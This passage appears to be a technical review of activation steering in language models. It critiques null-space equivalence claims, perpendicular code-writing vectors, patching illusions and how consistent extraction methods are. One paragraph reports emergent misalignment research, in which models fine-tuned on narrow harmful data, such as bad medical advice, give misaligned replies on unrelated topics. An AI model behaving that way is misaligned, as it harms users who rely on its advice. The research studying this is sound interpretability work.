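The paper uses this ceiling to explain why some ratios exceed 100% and why scores under the two vectors barely correlate across prompts. The correlations range from −0.03 to 0.41, although the test plan had predicted high ones. But a ceiling also weakens the main result, because it would make an effective vector and a useless one score the same. It could also explain why DiffMean and a principal component scored nearly the same despite a cosine of −0.54. A simple control would be to steer with −v. If v and −v also scored the same, the test could not detect steering.

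The results on other kinds of prompts are weaker still. Venkatesh and Kurapath repeated the random-vector test on standard prompts, new topics such as medicine and law, new genres such as tweets and academic writing, and safety-related prompts. With three traits and two models, this gave 24 values of d, from 0.21 to 0.63. All 24 exceed their own threshold of 0.2, yet they call the result robust equivalence. They also state that 88% of the values are below 0.5, but their table shows 17 of 24 (71%). Even for the standard prompts, d was between 0.22 and 0.44, several times the values in the main test. Some of the increase could be due to chance if these test sets were smaller, but the results don't support a claim that the equivalence holds across different kinds of prompts.

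### Did the output stay the same?

The proof concerns the model's full output, so the logits are a better test than a trait score.

The first is an estimate of the size of the null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath give the rank as 57 for Llama and 139 for Qwen, which would leave 4,039 and 1,909 null dimensions, or 98.6% and 93.2% of the total. (The paper prints 94.3% and 86.1%.) However, they derived the ranks from a covariance matrix computed on 200 prompts, not from the Jacobian. A covariance matrix does not measure how the output responds to a push, and one computed from 200 data points has a rank of at most 200. This method would therefore have counted at least 95% of Llama's dimensions and 90% of Qwen's as null, whatever their effect on the output.

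The second is a direct comparison of logits, this time with a v⊥ as long as v. For formality in Qwen, adding v⊥ moved the logits by a distance of 40.9, almost as far as the 43.7 produced by steering.

Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise a ratio:

R = (distance between the logits for v and for v + v⊥) / (distance between the logits for v and for a random vector of the same length)

R was below 1 in every case, which they take as evidence of equivalence. But we can work out what R should be without any null space. Let s be the distance that v moves the logits and a the distance that a random vector of the same length moves them. In the linear approximation, the numerator is a. The denominator compares two unrelated changes, which are roughly perpendicular, so it is √(s² + a²). Then

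R = a / √(s² + a²)

This is less than 1 for any a and s. If random vectors affect the logits exactly as much as steering does, R is 0.71, and in the five-trait version Qwen's ratios are close to that. A true null vector would give R = 0. Solving the formula for a/s gives the relative effect of a random vector for each ratio in the three-trait version:

| Model | Trait | R | Implied effect of a random vector, relative to steering | Same top token with v and v + v⊥ |
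|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Humour | 0.90 | 2.06 | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Formality | 0.76 | 1.17 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Politeness | 0.75 | 1.13 | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Humour | 0.64 | 0.83 | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Formality | 0.49 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Politeness | 0.65 | 0.86 | 91% |

In Llama, the steering vectors do have somewhat more effect than random ones. In Qwen, they have about the same effect or less.

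The last column is weak evidence for equivalence, even though the most likely next token usually stayed the same. Both vectors had small effects, so most top tokens would probably have been the same with no steering. Qwen's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so a total distance of 43.7 is a typical change of 43.7/√152,000, or 0.11, in each logit. This multiplies a token's odds by only about 1.12, although a few logits may have changed much more.

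Venkatesh and Kurapath compare the effect of v to a steady north wind and that of v⊥ to turbulence, which may carry as much energy but doesn't push in any consistent direction. This is a reasonable explanation of why a random vector doesn't change formality scores, but it also implies that the output changes. Two vectors can have the same effect on a trait score and still produce different next-token probabilities, and so potentially different side effects. The tests can at most show that the vectors are equivalent on the trait score, and even that would require a trait whose score visibly responds to steering.

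### Hundreds of perpendicular "write code" vectors

An experiment from July 2024 aimed at a closer match. A researcher reported more than 800 vectors, all at right angles to one another, that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in program code. The search worked as follows:

1. Start with a vector of length 7 that makes the model write code when added at layer 8.
2. Run the model with this vector on one prompt, and record the activation at layer 16, averaged over the tokens.
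3. Train a new vector, also added at layer 8, to reproduce that layer-16 average. After each training step, remove any component along the vectors already found.
4. Add the new vector to the list and repeat.

Activations in this model have 2,048 coordinates, so there can be at most 2,048 such vectors. The search produced 1,558 before the new ones shrank towards zero. The researcher read the outputs and found that most vectors up to the 800s made the model write code, usually in Python. Later results were mixed, and few vectors after about the 1,030th produced any code. The next-token probabilities also stayed very close to those under the original vector until about the 700th. This comparison used only one position in one prompt, but the researcher reported that the behaviour carried over to other prompts.

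The new vectors were much longer than the original, at around 20. When the researcher shortened some of them to 7, the model no longer produced code and answered normally. The vectors therefore match the original only at particular strengths, so they don't meet Venkatesh and Kurapath's definition of equivalence, which requires the same output at every strength.

The researcher suggested that the model stores a common concept such as code redundantly, so that it can combine the concept with many others without interference. Such redundancy may well exist, but the researcher doubted that it would take 800 copies. Another suggestion was that the vectors push activations far outside the range that ordinary text produces, and that the model happens to respond with code. The vectors are long, which supports this, but the search did not penalise length, so shorter vectors that it missed may exist.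 One could check whether activations contain any of these vectors when the model writes code without steering.

A third explanation is that all the vectors share a small component along one true code direction. Bessel's inequality limits how large it can be. For perpendicular vectors u₁, …, uₙ of length 1 and any direction d of length 1,

(u₁ · d)² + … + (uₙ · d)² ≤ 1

The terms on the left are the squared lengths of d's components along n perpendicular axes, and by Pythagoras' theorem they cannot add up to more than d's own squared length. If every vector has a cosine of at least c with d, then nc² ≤ 1, so

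c ≤ 1/√n

For n = 800, the shared cosine is at most 0.035, an angle of 88°.

A vector of length 20 whose cosine with d is 0.035 has a component of only 0.71 along d. If that component alone made the model write code, a vector of length 0.71 pointing along d would do so too. In 2,048 dimensions, a random cosine has a standard deviation of 0.022, so about one in 18 random vectors of length 20 would have a component of at least 0.71 along d and would also make the model write code. That seems far too many. In a check that another researcher ran on the published code, random vectors led to layer-16 activations that were quite unlike one another, while the code vectors led to very similar ones.

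Averages of the vectors provide more evidence. If each vector has a component of 0.71 along d, their average does too, and it should write code. But the average of the first 20 wrote none, and the average of the first two did so only sometimes. Someone then pointed out that averaging makes perpendicular vectors shorter. The average of n of them, each of length 20, has length

20/√n

which is 14 for two vectors and 4.5 for twenty. When the researcher multiplied the averages by √n to restore their length, they wrote code again.

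Together, these two results imply that the vectors' effects combine in some way, but not simply by adding up along one shared direction. The rescaled average of 20 vectors moves the activation by only 4.5 along each of them, and the vectors that the researcher tested alone had already failed at 7, so each vector can't be operating a separate switch for code. If their effects simply added up along one shared direction, the averages would have worked without rescaling.

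Both results fit a model in which several directions can trigger code and only the length of the steering vector's component in the space they span matters. Suppose there are 20 such directions. Bessel's inequality for subspaces allows 800 perpendicular unit vectors to each have a component of length √(20/800) ≈ 0.16 in this 20-dimensional space. A typical random unit vector has a component of about 0.10, and fewer than one in a thousand reach 0.16, so random vectors would rarely trigger code. The code vectors' components in this space would point in different directions, so averaging the vectors would shrink the component and rescaling the average would restore its length. If this model is right, reversing the sign of a code vector should, oddly, still produce code, which would be easy to test.

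Any such account involves nonlinearity. As one reply to the experiment stressed, layers 9 to 16 can turn very different inputs into nearly the same output. This is certainly part of the answer, but it mostly restates what the search was trained to find. It does show that the code vectors are not an example of Venkatesh and Kurapath's theorem. If they differed from one another only by null-space vectors, their average would also differ from each of them only by a null-space vector, and steering with it would have made the model write code, whatever the average's length.

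### Dormant directions

Activation patching, like steering, may change a model's output by a route the model does not normally use. Researchers copy an activation from the model's run on one text into its run on another and see how the output changes. In subspace patching, they copy only the component along a chosen direction. An expected change in the output is therefore not enough to show that the direction carries the concept.

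*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) showed that this conclusion can be wrong. In a small network that illustrates the problem, an input x produces the activation (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. The output is therefore x, all of it from the third coordinate. The first coordinate is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that changing it would change the output, but it is always 0.

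Take the inputs 1 and 3, with activations (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). Copying the first coordinate from the second run into the first gives (3, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Copying the second coordinate changes nothing, since it is 0 in both. But copying the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives

(1, 0, 1) + (1, 1, 0) = (2, 1, 1)

and the output is now 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, exactly as if the input had been 3. The variation in the disconnected coordinate has activated the dormant one. The direction passes the test perfectly, although it doesn't include the only coordinate that the network uses. Makelov and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the strongest illusion of this kind gives the two parts equal weight.

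They also found such a direction in a language model, in an MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately). According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching along this direction reduced the difference between two competing answers' logits by 46.7%, while replacing the MLP's whole activation increased it by 8%. Changing part of the activation had a much larger effect than replacing all of it, which suggests that the patch created an effect the model does not normally produce.

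Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition is too broad, because it can also count intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attribute the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The first objection has merit. Almost any direction can be split into a part that later layers ignore and a part that they use, so finding an ignored part is weak evidence of an illusion. It matters more whether the part they use is dormant on ordinary text. The small network shows that it can be, and the dispute is over how often this happens in real models.

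There is no simple way to detect this kind of illusion. Comparing a patch's effect with that of replacing the whole activation does not always help. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that the two effects are exactly the same in the three-coordinate example, and that a direction in the residual stream that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also has more effect than replacing the whole activation. The length of the code vectors gave some warning, but the size of a patch gives none, because a patch along one direction is never larger than the natural difference between the two activations.

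In the small network, the steering vectors (2, 0, 2), (0, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 0) each raise the output by 2. The last two are perpendicular, yet no test of the output can distinguish any of the three. Recorded activations can be used to tell them apart, because they never vary along the second coordinate. DiffMean between inputs 1 and 3 is (2, 0, 2), which has no dormant part, but half of its squared length lies along the disconnected first coordinate and does not affect the output. More generally, with enough pairs, DiffMean should exclude directions along which the two sides of the pairs do not differ, but include any along which they do, even if those directions do not affect the output. Training a vector only to produce a behaviour does not exclude dormant directions.

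*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) extends the distinction to interventions in general. It classes a change as harmless to many claims about how a network works if it lies in the behavioural null space, which is defined relative to a chosen set of inputs. For example, if a subspace affects later layers only through its sign, pushing an activation further in the same direction makes no difference. A change can be harmful to such claims if it activates hidden pathways or alters behaviour only on other inputs. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that harmless and harmful changes are hard to separate in practice because nobody knows in advance which successful interventions on a real network work for the right reason.

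## Do different extraction methods find the same direction?

Two vectors for the same concept can differ because researchers used different examples, prompt wording, datasets or extraction methods. Reported cosine similarities range from 0.99 to below 0, depending largely on which of these changed.

### New examples and new wording

Drawing new examples of the same kind changes a DiffMean vector the least. With 100 pairs, the cosine was already above 0.9 for most of Braun's 36 behaviours. Changing the type of prompt changes the vector far more. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun also built vectors for each behaviour from seven types of prompt, each with one or more of an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, and the answer to the question. Vectors for the same behaviour but different prompt types had cosines from 0.07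 to 0.86, and the lowest were between types with the answer and types without it. Braun suggests this is because the model is still computing the answer when the prompt leaves it out, but is computing what comes next when the prompt includes it.

Sampling error can't explain a cosine of 0.07. Braun used 250 pairs per vector, and even with the scatter estimated earlier (r = 31), two vectors from separate sets of 250 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.89. The prompt types must therefore capture partly different things.

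Yet no type steered consistently better than the others. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one type were usually easy to steer with the rest, and for many pairs of types the correlation across behaviours was above 0.8. The correlations across individual questions were much more mixed, and some were negative. Two vectors can therefore steer equally well on average but work on different questions. Braun also tested every vector on a single prompt format, which may have favoured the vectors built from that format.

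### New datasets and cues

In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's opinion. They steered the models to mention the cue in their written reasoning. They computed DiffMean vectors from replies that mentioned the cue and replies that did not, with a separate vector for each of three question sets: BBH (reasoning puzzles), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects).

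In Gemma-3 12B, the GPQA and MMLU vectors had a cosine of 0.78. A vector extracted from GPQA, MMLU and BBH pooled together had cosines of 0.91 with the GPQA vector and 0.72 with the MMLU vector, although some of that agreement is automatic because the pool contains both sets. The BBH vector was nearly perpendicular to all the others, with cosines of 0.04 to 0.17.

This is hard to attribute to the dataset, because Nguyen and colleagues chose a layer separately for each vector, taking the BBH vector from layer 3 and the others from layers 10, 15 and 27. The vectors for different cues show a similar pattern. Three of the four had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, while the fourth, from layer 7, had slightly negative cosines with the rest. When the researchers built cue vectors from templated replies at one middle layer, the average cosine was 0.88 and the fourth cue no longer stood out.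 But the templates probably share wording across cues, which would also raise the cosines.

The similarity between vectors did not reliably predict whether they worked. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the vectors for different datasets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, yet steering had almost no effect. In Gemma, the BBH vector increased mentions of the cue on MMLU even though it was perpendicular to the MMLU vector. Across all pairs of datasets, when a vector from one dataset was used on another, its effect had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of the second dataset's own vector, but only 0.22 with its effect on the dataset it came from. The 0.97 is inflated because both effects were measured on the same test questions. When they are measured on separate halves of the questions, the correlation falls to 0.75.

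Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the vectors generalise, but almost any vector may have a similar effect on a given dataset. On MMLU, steering raised the share of Gemma's replies that mentioned the cue from 62% to 89%, but tripling the steering strength from 2.5 to 7.5 made no difference. On GPQA, 22% of replies gained a mention and 16% lost one, which looks more like a general disturbance than a shift in one direction. Steering with random vectors of the same length would test this.

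Separately fine-tuned models provide better evidence of convergence. Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports evidence that models fine-tuned on different narrow datasets converge on nearly the same direction. One such model gave misaligned replies 17% of the time. Removing its DiffMean direction for misalignment from the activations at every layer reduced this to 0.25%, and removing it at layer 24 alone reduced it to 4%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ranks their attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by how much each head contributes to the misalignment direction. Three of the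 top five heads were in the same places in all three versions.

The directions do converge across datasets, but under conditions that favour convergence. The fine-tuned models share a starting model, which may already have contained the direction, and all the directions were extracted with DiffMean. The direction also explains less about the fine-tuning than about the activations, because removing it from the weight changes only reduced misalignment from 17% to 13%.

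### Different methods on the same concept

DiffMean and a probe can give almost the same vector. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that the cosine between the two, averaged across layers, was 0.99 for compassion in a Llama model, 0.98 for compassion in a Qwen model, and 0.94 for honesty in Llama. It was only 0.80 for honesty in Qwen, where activations on the two kinds of text overlapped more.

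Other pairs of methods differ much more. Venkatesh and Kurapath found cosines as low as −0.54 between DiffMean and the first principal component. Nguyen and colleagues also trained vectors by gradient descent to make the model more likely to write a chosen text that acknowledges the cue or states an intention to consider hints. These vectors were nearly perpendicular to the DiffMean vectors in all three models, with cosines of at most 0.04 in absolute value. All the methods still had similar effects, and on MMLU they raised Gemma-3 12B's rate of mentioning the cue by 24 to 28 percentage points.

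This doesn't establish that perpendicular vectors can have the same effect, because the perpendicular vectors and the clear effect come from different settings. The cosines are for GPQA, where DiffMean raised the rate by only 6 points, with a 90% interval of plus or minus 9.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark, suggests that the choice of method matters a great deal. It compared methods on lists of 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 144 training texts per concept. For detection, it measured how often a text with the concept scores higher than one without it (0.5 is chance). For steering, a language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on any rating makes it zero.

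| Method | Detection | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| SAE entry | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

DiffMean and the probe were equally good at detecting concepts, but DiffMean's steering score was more than twice the probe's. Wu and colleagues scaled both vectors to length 1 and tuned the strength for each concept, so vector length can't explain this gap, though it might explain the one in Im and Li's tests. The result fits the distinction between directions for detecting a concept and directions for writing it. DiffMean also scored more than twice as high as the first principal component, so a sufficiently sensitive test can reveal a difference between two methods that Venkatesh and Kurapath found equivalent.

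*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) helps explain how different vectors can detect a concept equally well. It compares probes for different kinds of truthfulness using a cosine weighted by the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one kind of truthfulness worked on another, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. The activations had 8,192 coordinates but varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions, so a probe's weights along the other directions hardly affect its predictions.

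Suppose two probes have weights (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), and the three coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 100, 0.01 and 0.01. The ordinary cosine between the probes is 0.1, but the weighted cosine is 0.999, so they make nearly identical predictions. They are very different as steering vectors, because 90% of each one's squared length lies in a coordinate that hardly varies in ordinary text, the second coordinate for one probe and the third for the other. A high weighted cosine therefore shows that two probes detect the same thing, but it is only weak evidence that steering with them will have the same effect.

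The SAE result in AxBench depends on which dictionary entry is picked. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used a supervised procedure to select and label entries, and scored close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that averaged 0.615 on the benchmark. The SAE's dictionary evidently contained better steering directions than those found using its original labels.

How the vector is trained also matters. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) compares three ways of obtaining a fixed vector for one layer: DiffMean, training the vector to raise the probability of replies that show the concept, and training it to reproduce the activations caused by a prompt that asks for the concept. The concept columns below use AxBench's scale. The persona columns give scores out of 100 for traits such as sycophancy, with the steering strength set so that coherence stays at 80.

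| Vector | Concepts, Gemma-2-2B | Concepts, Gemma-2-9B | Personas, Llama-3.2-3B | Personas, Llama-3.1-8B | Personas, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.178 | 0.322 | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Likelihood | 0.504 | 0.633 | 72.5 | 88.4 | 69.5 |
| Imitating a prompt | 0.311 | 0.903 | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |

Tuning the strength removes any advantage from a vector's length, so the large gaps in the table should mostly reflect direction. But the ranking changes with the model. DiffMean is the worst method in four columns and the best in the fifth. Scores can also differ greatly between vectors trained for much the same purpose. At the layer of Gemma-2-2B where Heyman and Vandeputte's likelihood vector scored 0.504, one from Wu and colleagues scored 0.001, presumably because they trained and scaled it differently.

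None of the single-layer vectors in the concept columns beat prompting, which scored 0.731 in the smaller Gemma model and 1.075 in the larger. Heyman and Vandeputte beat it, scoring 0.871 and 1.120, by steering at every layer and letting the strength vary from token to token. Much of prompting's advantage may therefore come from where and how strongly it changes the activations, which no single fixed vector can reproduce.

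### Three emotions with nearly the same vector

Sometimes one method finds nearly the same direction for different concepts. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, studied this in Moshi, an open speech model that listens and talks at the same time. To get a vector for each of four emotions, Kuli subtracted the average activation on neutral recordings from the average on recordings of that emotion. The recordings came from ten speakers, so Kuli could build each vector twice, using a different half of the speakers each time, and compare the two.

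The "angry" vectors from the two halves had a cosine of 0.65, but "angry" from one half and "surprise" from the other had a cosine of 0.60. For "happy", the cosine was 0.60 between the two halves and 0.59 with "surprise". Only "sad" was clearly distinct, with a cosine between the two halves that was 0.58 higher than its cosine with any other emotion.

Kuli then steered Moshi while it spoke 720 emotionally neutral sentences, and an automatic classifier estimated the probability of each emotion:

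| Target | Lead over the nearest other emotion (cosine) | Target's score when steered | Target's score in real speech | Strongest other emotion when steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.05 | 0.177 | 0.717 | Happy, 0.328 |
| Happy | 0.01 | 0.481 | 0.633 | Surprise, 0.276 |
| Surprise | 0.01–0.05 | 0.136 | 0.458 | Happy, 0.463 |
| Sad | 0.58 | 0.650 | 0.448 | Happy, 0.037 |

The emotion vectors nearly eliminated the neutral score, whereas four random vectors of the same length left the speech mostly neutral. But only the "sad" vector fully reached its target. With the "angry" and "surprise" vectors, the speech sounded more like happiness than the intended emotion.

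"Happy" also did fairly well, at 76% of the score for real speech, even though its vector had the smallest lead. A likely reason is that steering along the direction shared by the three emotions produces speech that the classifier labels happy. Steering towards any of the three would then produce speech with that label, which counts as a success only when the target is "happy".

We can estimate how close the true directions for "angry" and "surprise" are. If each half of the speakers gives the true direction plus independent error, the cosine between the two "angry" vectors, 0.65, is the square of each vector's cosine with the true direction. Each vector's cosine with the true direction is then √0.65 ≈ 0.81, an error of about 36°. If the "surprise" vectors are about as accurate, the cosine between the true directions for the two emotions is 0.60/0.65 ≈ 0.92, or 23°. The error from using five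 speakers is therefore larger than the angle between the two emotions. Using all ten speakers would reduce the error to about 27°, which is still larger than that angle.

This is a measured case of near-degeneracy, in which the data determine roughly where the three emotions lie but not which direction belongs to which emotion. Kuli compared each emotion only with neutral speech, so whatever the three have in common dominates all three vectors. In the principal-component examples, the cause was instead near-equal variances. The activations do contain the information needed to separate the emotions. At layer 24, a probe distinguished "angry" from "surprise" with 87.5% accuracy on speakers it had not been trained on.

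One remedy is to remove the part the vectors share. Kuli took the leading direction of the four vectors. Its cosines with the three similar emotions were 0.89 to 0.94, but its absolute cosine with "sad" was only 0.245. Removing half of the "angry" vector's component along this direction raised the anger score from 0.184 to 0.288 and halved the happiness score. Removing the whole component lowered the anger score to 0.016. Any removal made "surprise" worse, and "sad" barely changed.

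The estimate above suggests why full removal fails. Full removal leaves each of the three vectors with only 34% to 46% of its length. An error of 27° alone puts 46% of a vector's length at right angles to the true direction, so what remains could be mostly error. Scaling the remainder back up to full strength, as Kuli did, amplifies that error.

Besides the problem with the vectors, Moshi may be bad at sounding angry. When Kuli passed real angry recordings through Moshi's speech output, their average anger score fell from 0.791 to 0.315. This limitation explains much less of the failure for "surprise", because surprised recordings kept 77% of their score. The experiment covers one model and one set of recordings, and no human listeners checked the classifier.

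### Does a well-determined direction steer better?

If a badly determined direction is a handicap, behaviours with well-determined directions should be easier to steer. Braun found this across the 36 behaviours. One predictor was agreement, the average cosine between the individual pair differences and their mean. Another was separation, measured by projecting the activations onto the steering direction and computing

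d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √(½(s⁺² + s⁻²))

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the average positions of the two sides and s⁺ and s⁻ their standard deviations. Higher values of either went with larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired.

In Braun's data, a typical pair difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. A larger ratio indicates less agreement, because averaging shortens the differences only if they point in different directions. If the differences all have similar lengths, their average cosine with the steering vector is the inverse of this ratio, or about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and below 0.25 for the least. The scatter ratio r, which is the squared length ratio minus 1, is about 3 for the most steerable and at least 15 for the least. With 50 pairs, the DiffMean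 vector would then have a cosine with the ideal direction of 0.97 for the most steerable behaviours and at most 0.88 for the least.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |v|² / (tr Σ⁺ + tr Σ⁻)

Here v is the DiffMean vector, and Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ are the covariance matrices of the two sides. The correlation between SNR and steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82 in every model, and 0.74 overall after controlling for either dataset or layer. In synthetic data with a known true direction, SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely DiffMean matched that direction. This second correlation is almost mathematically guaranteed, because if the two sides vary independently, SNR is approximately 1/r, and r and the number of pairs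 determine the expected cosine between DiffMean and its target.

Both studies define the steering vector as the unscaled mean difference, so a behaviour whose differences agree gets a longer vector and a bigger push at the same steering strength. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect vector length, but not all of it can, because a bigger push in the same direction doesn't explain why steering these behaviours backfires on fewer questions.

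Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, reached the opposite conclusion. Across 50 behaviours, from writing in capitals to imitating Marie Curie, they found a correlation of −0.045 between separation and steering success. With 50 behaviours, the 95% interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so bad luck is not a plausible reason for missing a correlation of 0.7. The designs differ in ways that matter more:

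| | Braun | Bhattarai and Alhanai | Bas and Novak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 2-7B-Chat | Six, with 3 to 14 billion parameters | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Predictor | Agreement; separation divided by spread | Squared separation divided by spread; agreement | Separation alone |
| Measure of success | Change in the scores of multiple-choice answers | Change in those scores per unit of strength | Trait score of written replies |
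| Result | Both predict success | Both predict success | No relationship |

Separation alone does not measure how well the data determine a direction. The activations on the two sides can be far apart on average and still overlap if they vary widely. Bas and Novak also describe their measure in two incompatible ways, once as a difference between activations and once as a difference between the trait scores of the training texts. They use the trait score itself rather than its increase, so a model that is already agreeable gets a high score for agreeableness with any vector. Their result is a good reason to distrust raw separation, but it doesn't refute the other two studies.

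Another of their findings supports the case for well-determined directions. As they added examples, the raw difference between the two sides shrank, yet steering improved. Sampling error would produce both effects, because it lengthens the DiffMean vector on average and turns it away from the ideal mean difference, μ. The expected squared length of a vector from N pairs is |μ|²(1 + r/N). At r = 31, a vector from 10 pairs is about 2.0 times as long as μ and has a cosine of only 0.49 with it. With 100 pairs, it is 1.14 times as long and the cosine is 0.87.

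Bas and Novak's objection does have force for open-ended writing. Multiple-choice scores don't measure whether a steered model still writes sensibly, and in their tests steering cut average coherence to 49 out of 100, compared with about 88 for prompting. A predictor of multiple-choice scores may therefore not predict the quality of written replies.

A more precisely estimated direction does not necessarily steer better. In Braun's comparison of prompt types, adding an instruction and leaving out the answer made the pair differences so similar that, for most behaviours, a vector computed from 10 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector. These vectors steered no better than the ones that needed 150 pairs to become that stable.

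## What does the error in an estimated direction do to the output?

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that behaviours whose vectors stabilise after fewer examples tend to be easier to steer. But the same vector is applied to every prompt, so even an average estimated without error may suit some prompts and not others.

### One vector, many prompts

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic study of this variation in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built DiffMean vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions and steered two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they measured the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer at every strength. The slope of this difference against steering strength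 is the question's steerability, and a negative slope means steering has the opposite of its intended effect on that question.

Every behaviour had some questions with negative slopes, and for several behaviours almost half the slopes were negative. Some question sets, including one about preferring quick rewards, split into two clusters, one of which can lie below zero. An average effect near zero can therefore result from large effects in opposite directions.

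Part of the variation comes from the question format. Some behaviours were much easier to steer when the target answer was A, and others when it was B, even though the training pairs used each letter equally often, which should have kept the vector from favouring either. There was a similar bias between "Yes" and "No". These biases account for much of the variance in some question sets and very little in others.

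Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model were usually easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that DiffMean works for concepts whose direction lines up with the model's output vectors for the relevant words. Predicting which prompts a vector will work on is much harder than predicting which behaviours can be steered.

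For a small push along v, the slope of a prompt's logit gap is g · v, where g is the gradient of that gap. Steering therefore backfires when v is more than 90° from g. This does not explain why g varies so much between prompts about the same behaviour.

### An axis for each prompt

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, propose a geometric explanation. Let r be the point that represents the model's ordinary answer to one prompt, and r_c the point for a fluent answer that shows the target concept. The ideal shift for this prompt is

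v_d = r_c − r

and the line along it is the prompt's axis.

Gao and colleagues still assume that concepts are directions, but they do not assume that independent concepts are perpendicular. A space with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, so if a model has more concepts than dimensions, some concepts' directions must overlap. The ideal shift is then a sum of contributions from several concepts, not only the target.

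Suppose that making a reply formal takes a contribution of (6, 3) from formality and (4, −3) from length. The ideal shift v_d is their sum, (10, 0), so the axis is the first coordinate. The sideways parts of the two contributions, 3 and −3, cancel. The sideways parts of any vectors that add up to v_d must cancel, because v_d has no sideways part. The cancellation is therefore a mathematical identity, which experiments could not confirm.

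A steering vector computed from many prompts will usually not lie exactly along this prompt's axis. If the vector is (8, 2), its off-axis component points to the same side of the axis as formality's, and steering adds extra formality. If it is (8, −2), the off-axis component points towards length instead. Both vectors have the same length and a cosine of 0.97 with the axis, but the first moves the reply 29% further along the formality direction than the second, so the cosine with the ideal shift doesn't determine the effect on the target.

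A real model has thousands of sideways dimensions. Gao and colleagues simplify them to two, the sideways part of the target concept and the main direction among the sideways parts of all other concepts, which together form what they call the normal plane. They divide this plane into sectors according to where the off-axis component points. In a sensitive sector, the off-axis component makes the target concept appear sooner, while in an insensitive sector it delays or suppresses the concept. The hypothesis gets its name from cylindrical coordinates, which are position along the axis, distance from it and angle around it.

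Their rule for drawing the sectors needs some repair. It writes the off-axis component as a weighted sum of the concepts' sideways parts and calls the sector sensitive if the target's weight exceeds the sum of the others. But the sideways parts cancel, so adding the same number to every weight changes nothing about the vector, and with three or more concepts it can reverse the comparison. The proofs use dot products instead, which avoids the problem. If s_c is the target's sideways part, the sideways parts of all other concepts add up to −s_c, and the target's advantage is

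v⊥ · s_c − v⊥ · (−s_c) = 2 v⊥ · s_c

The sensitive sector is then simply the half of the plane on the target concept's side.

### What the theorems allow us to predict

Gao and colleagues prove that the size of the off-axis component can be calculated from the steering vector v and the ideal shift alone. It is |v| sin θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. This is the size across all the off-axis dimensions, of which Gemma-2B has 2,047, not just in the plane. The part in the plane can't be larger than this total, but a component with a larger total can have a smaller part in the plane. For example, if the plane is the first two coordinates, the component (3, 0, 0) has length 3, all of it in the plane. The component (1, 0, 5) has length 5.1, but its part in the plane has length 1.

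Another theorem is that the steering vector and the ideal shift do not determine the sector, because different combinations of concepts can add up to the same shift. In the example, (10, 0) could also be the sum of (6, −3) from formality and (4, 3) from length, in which case (8, −2) would be the better steering vector.

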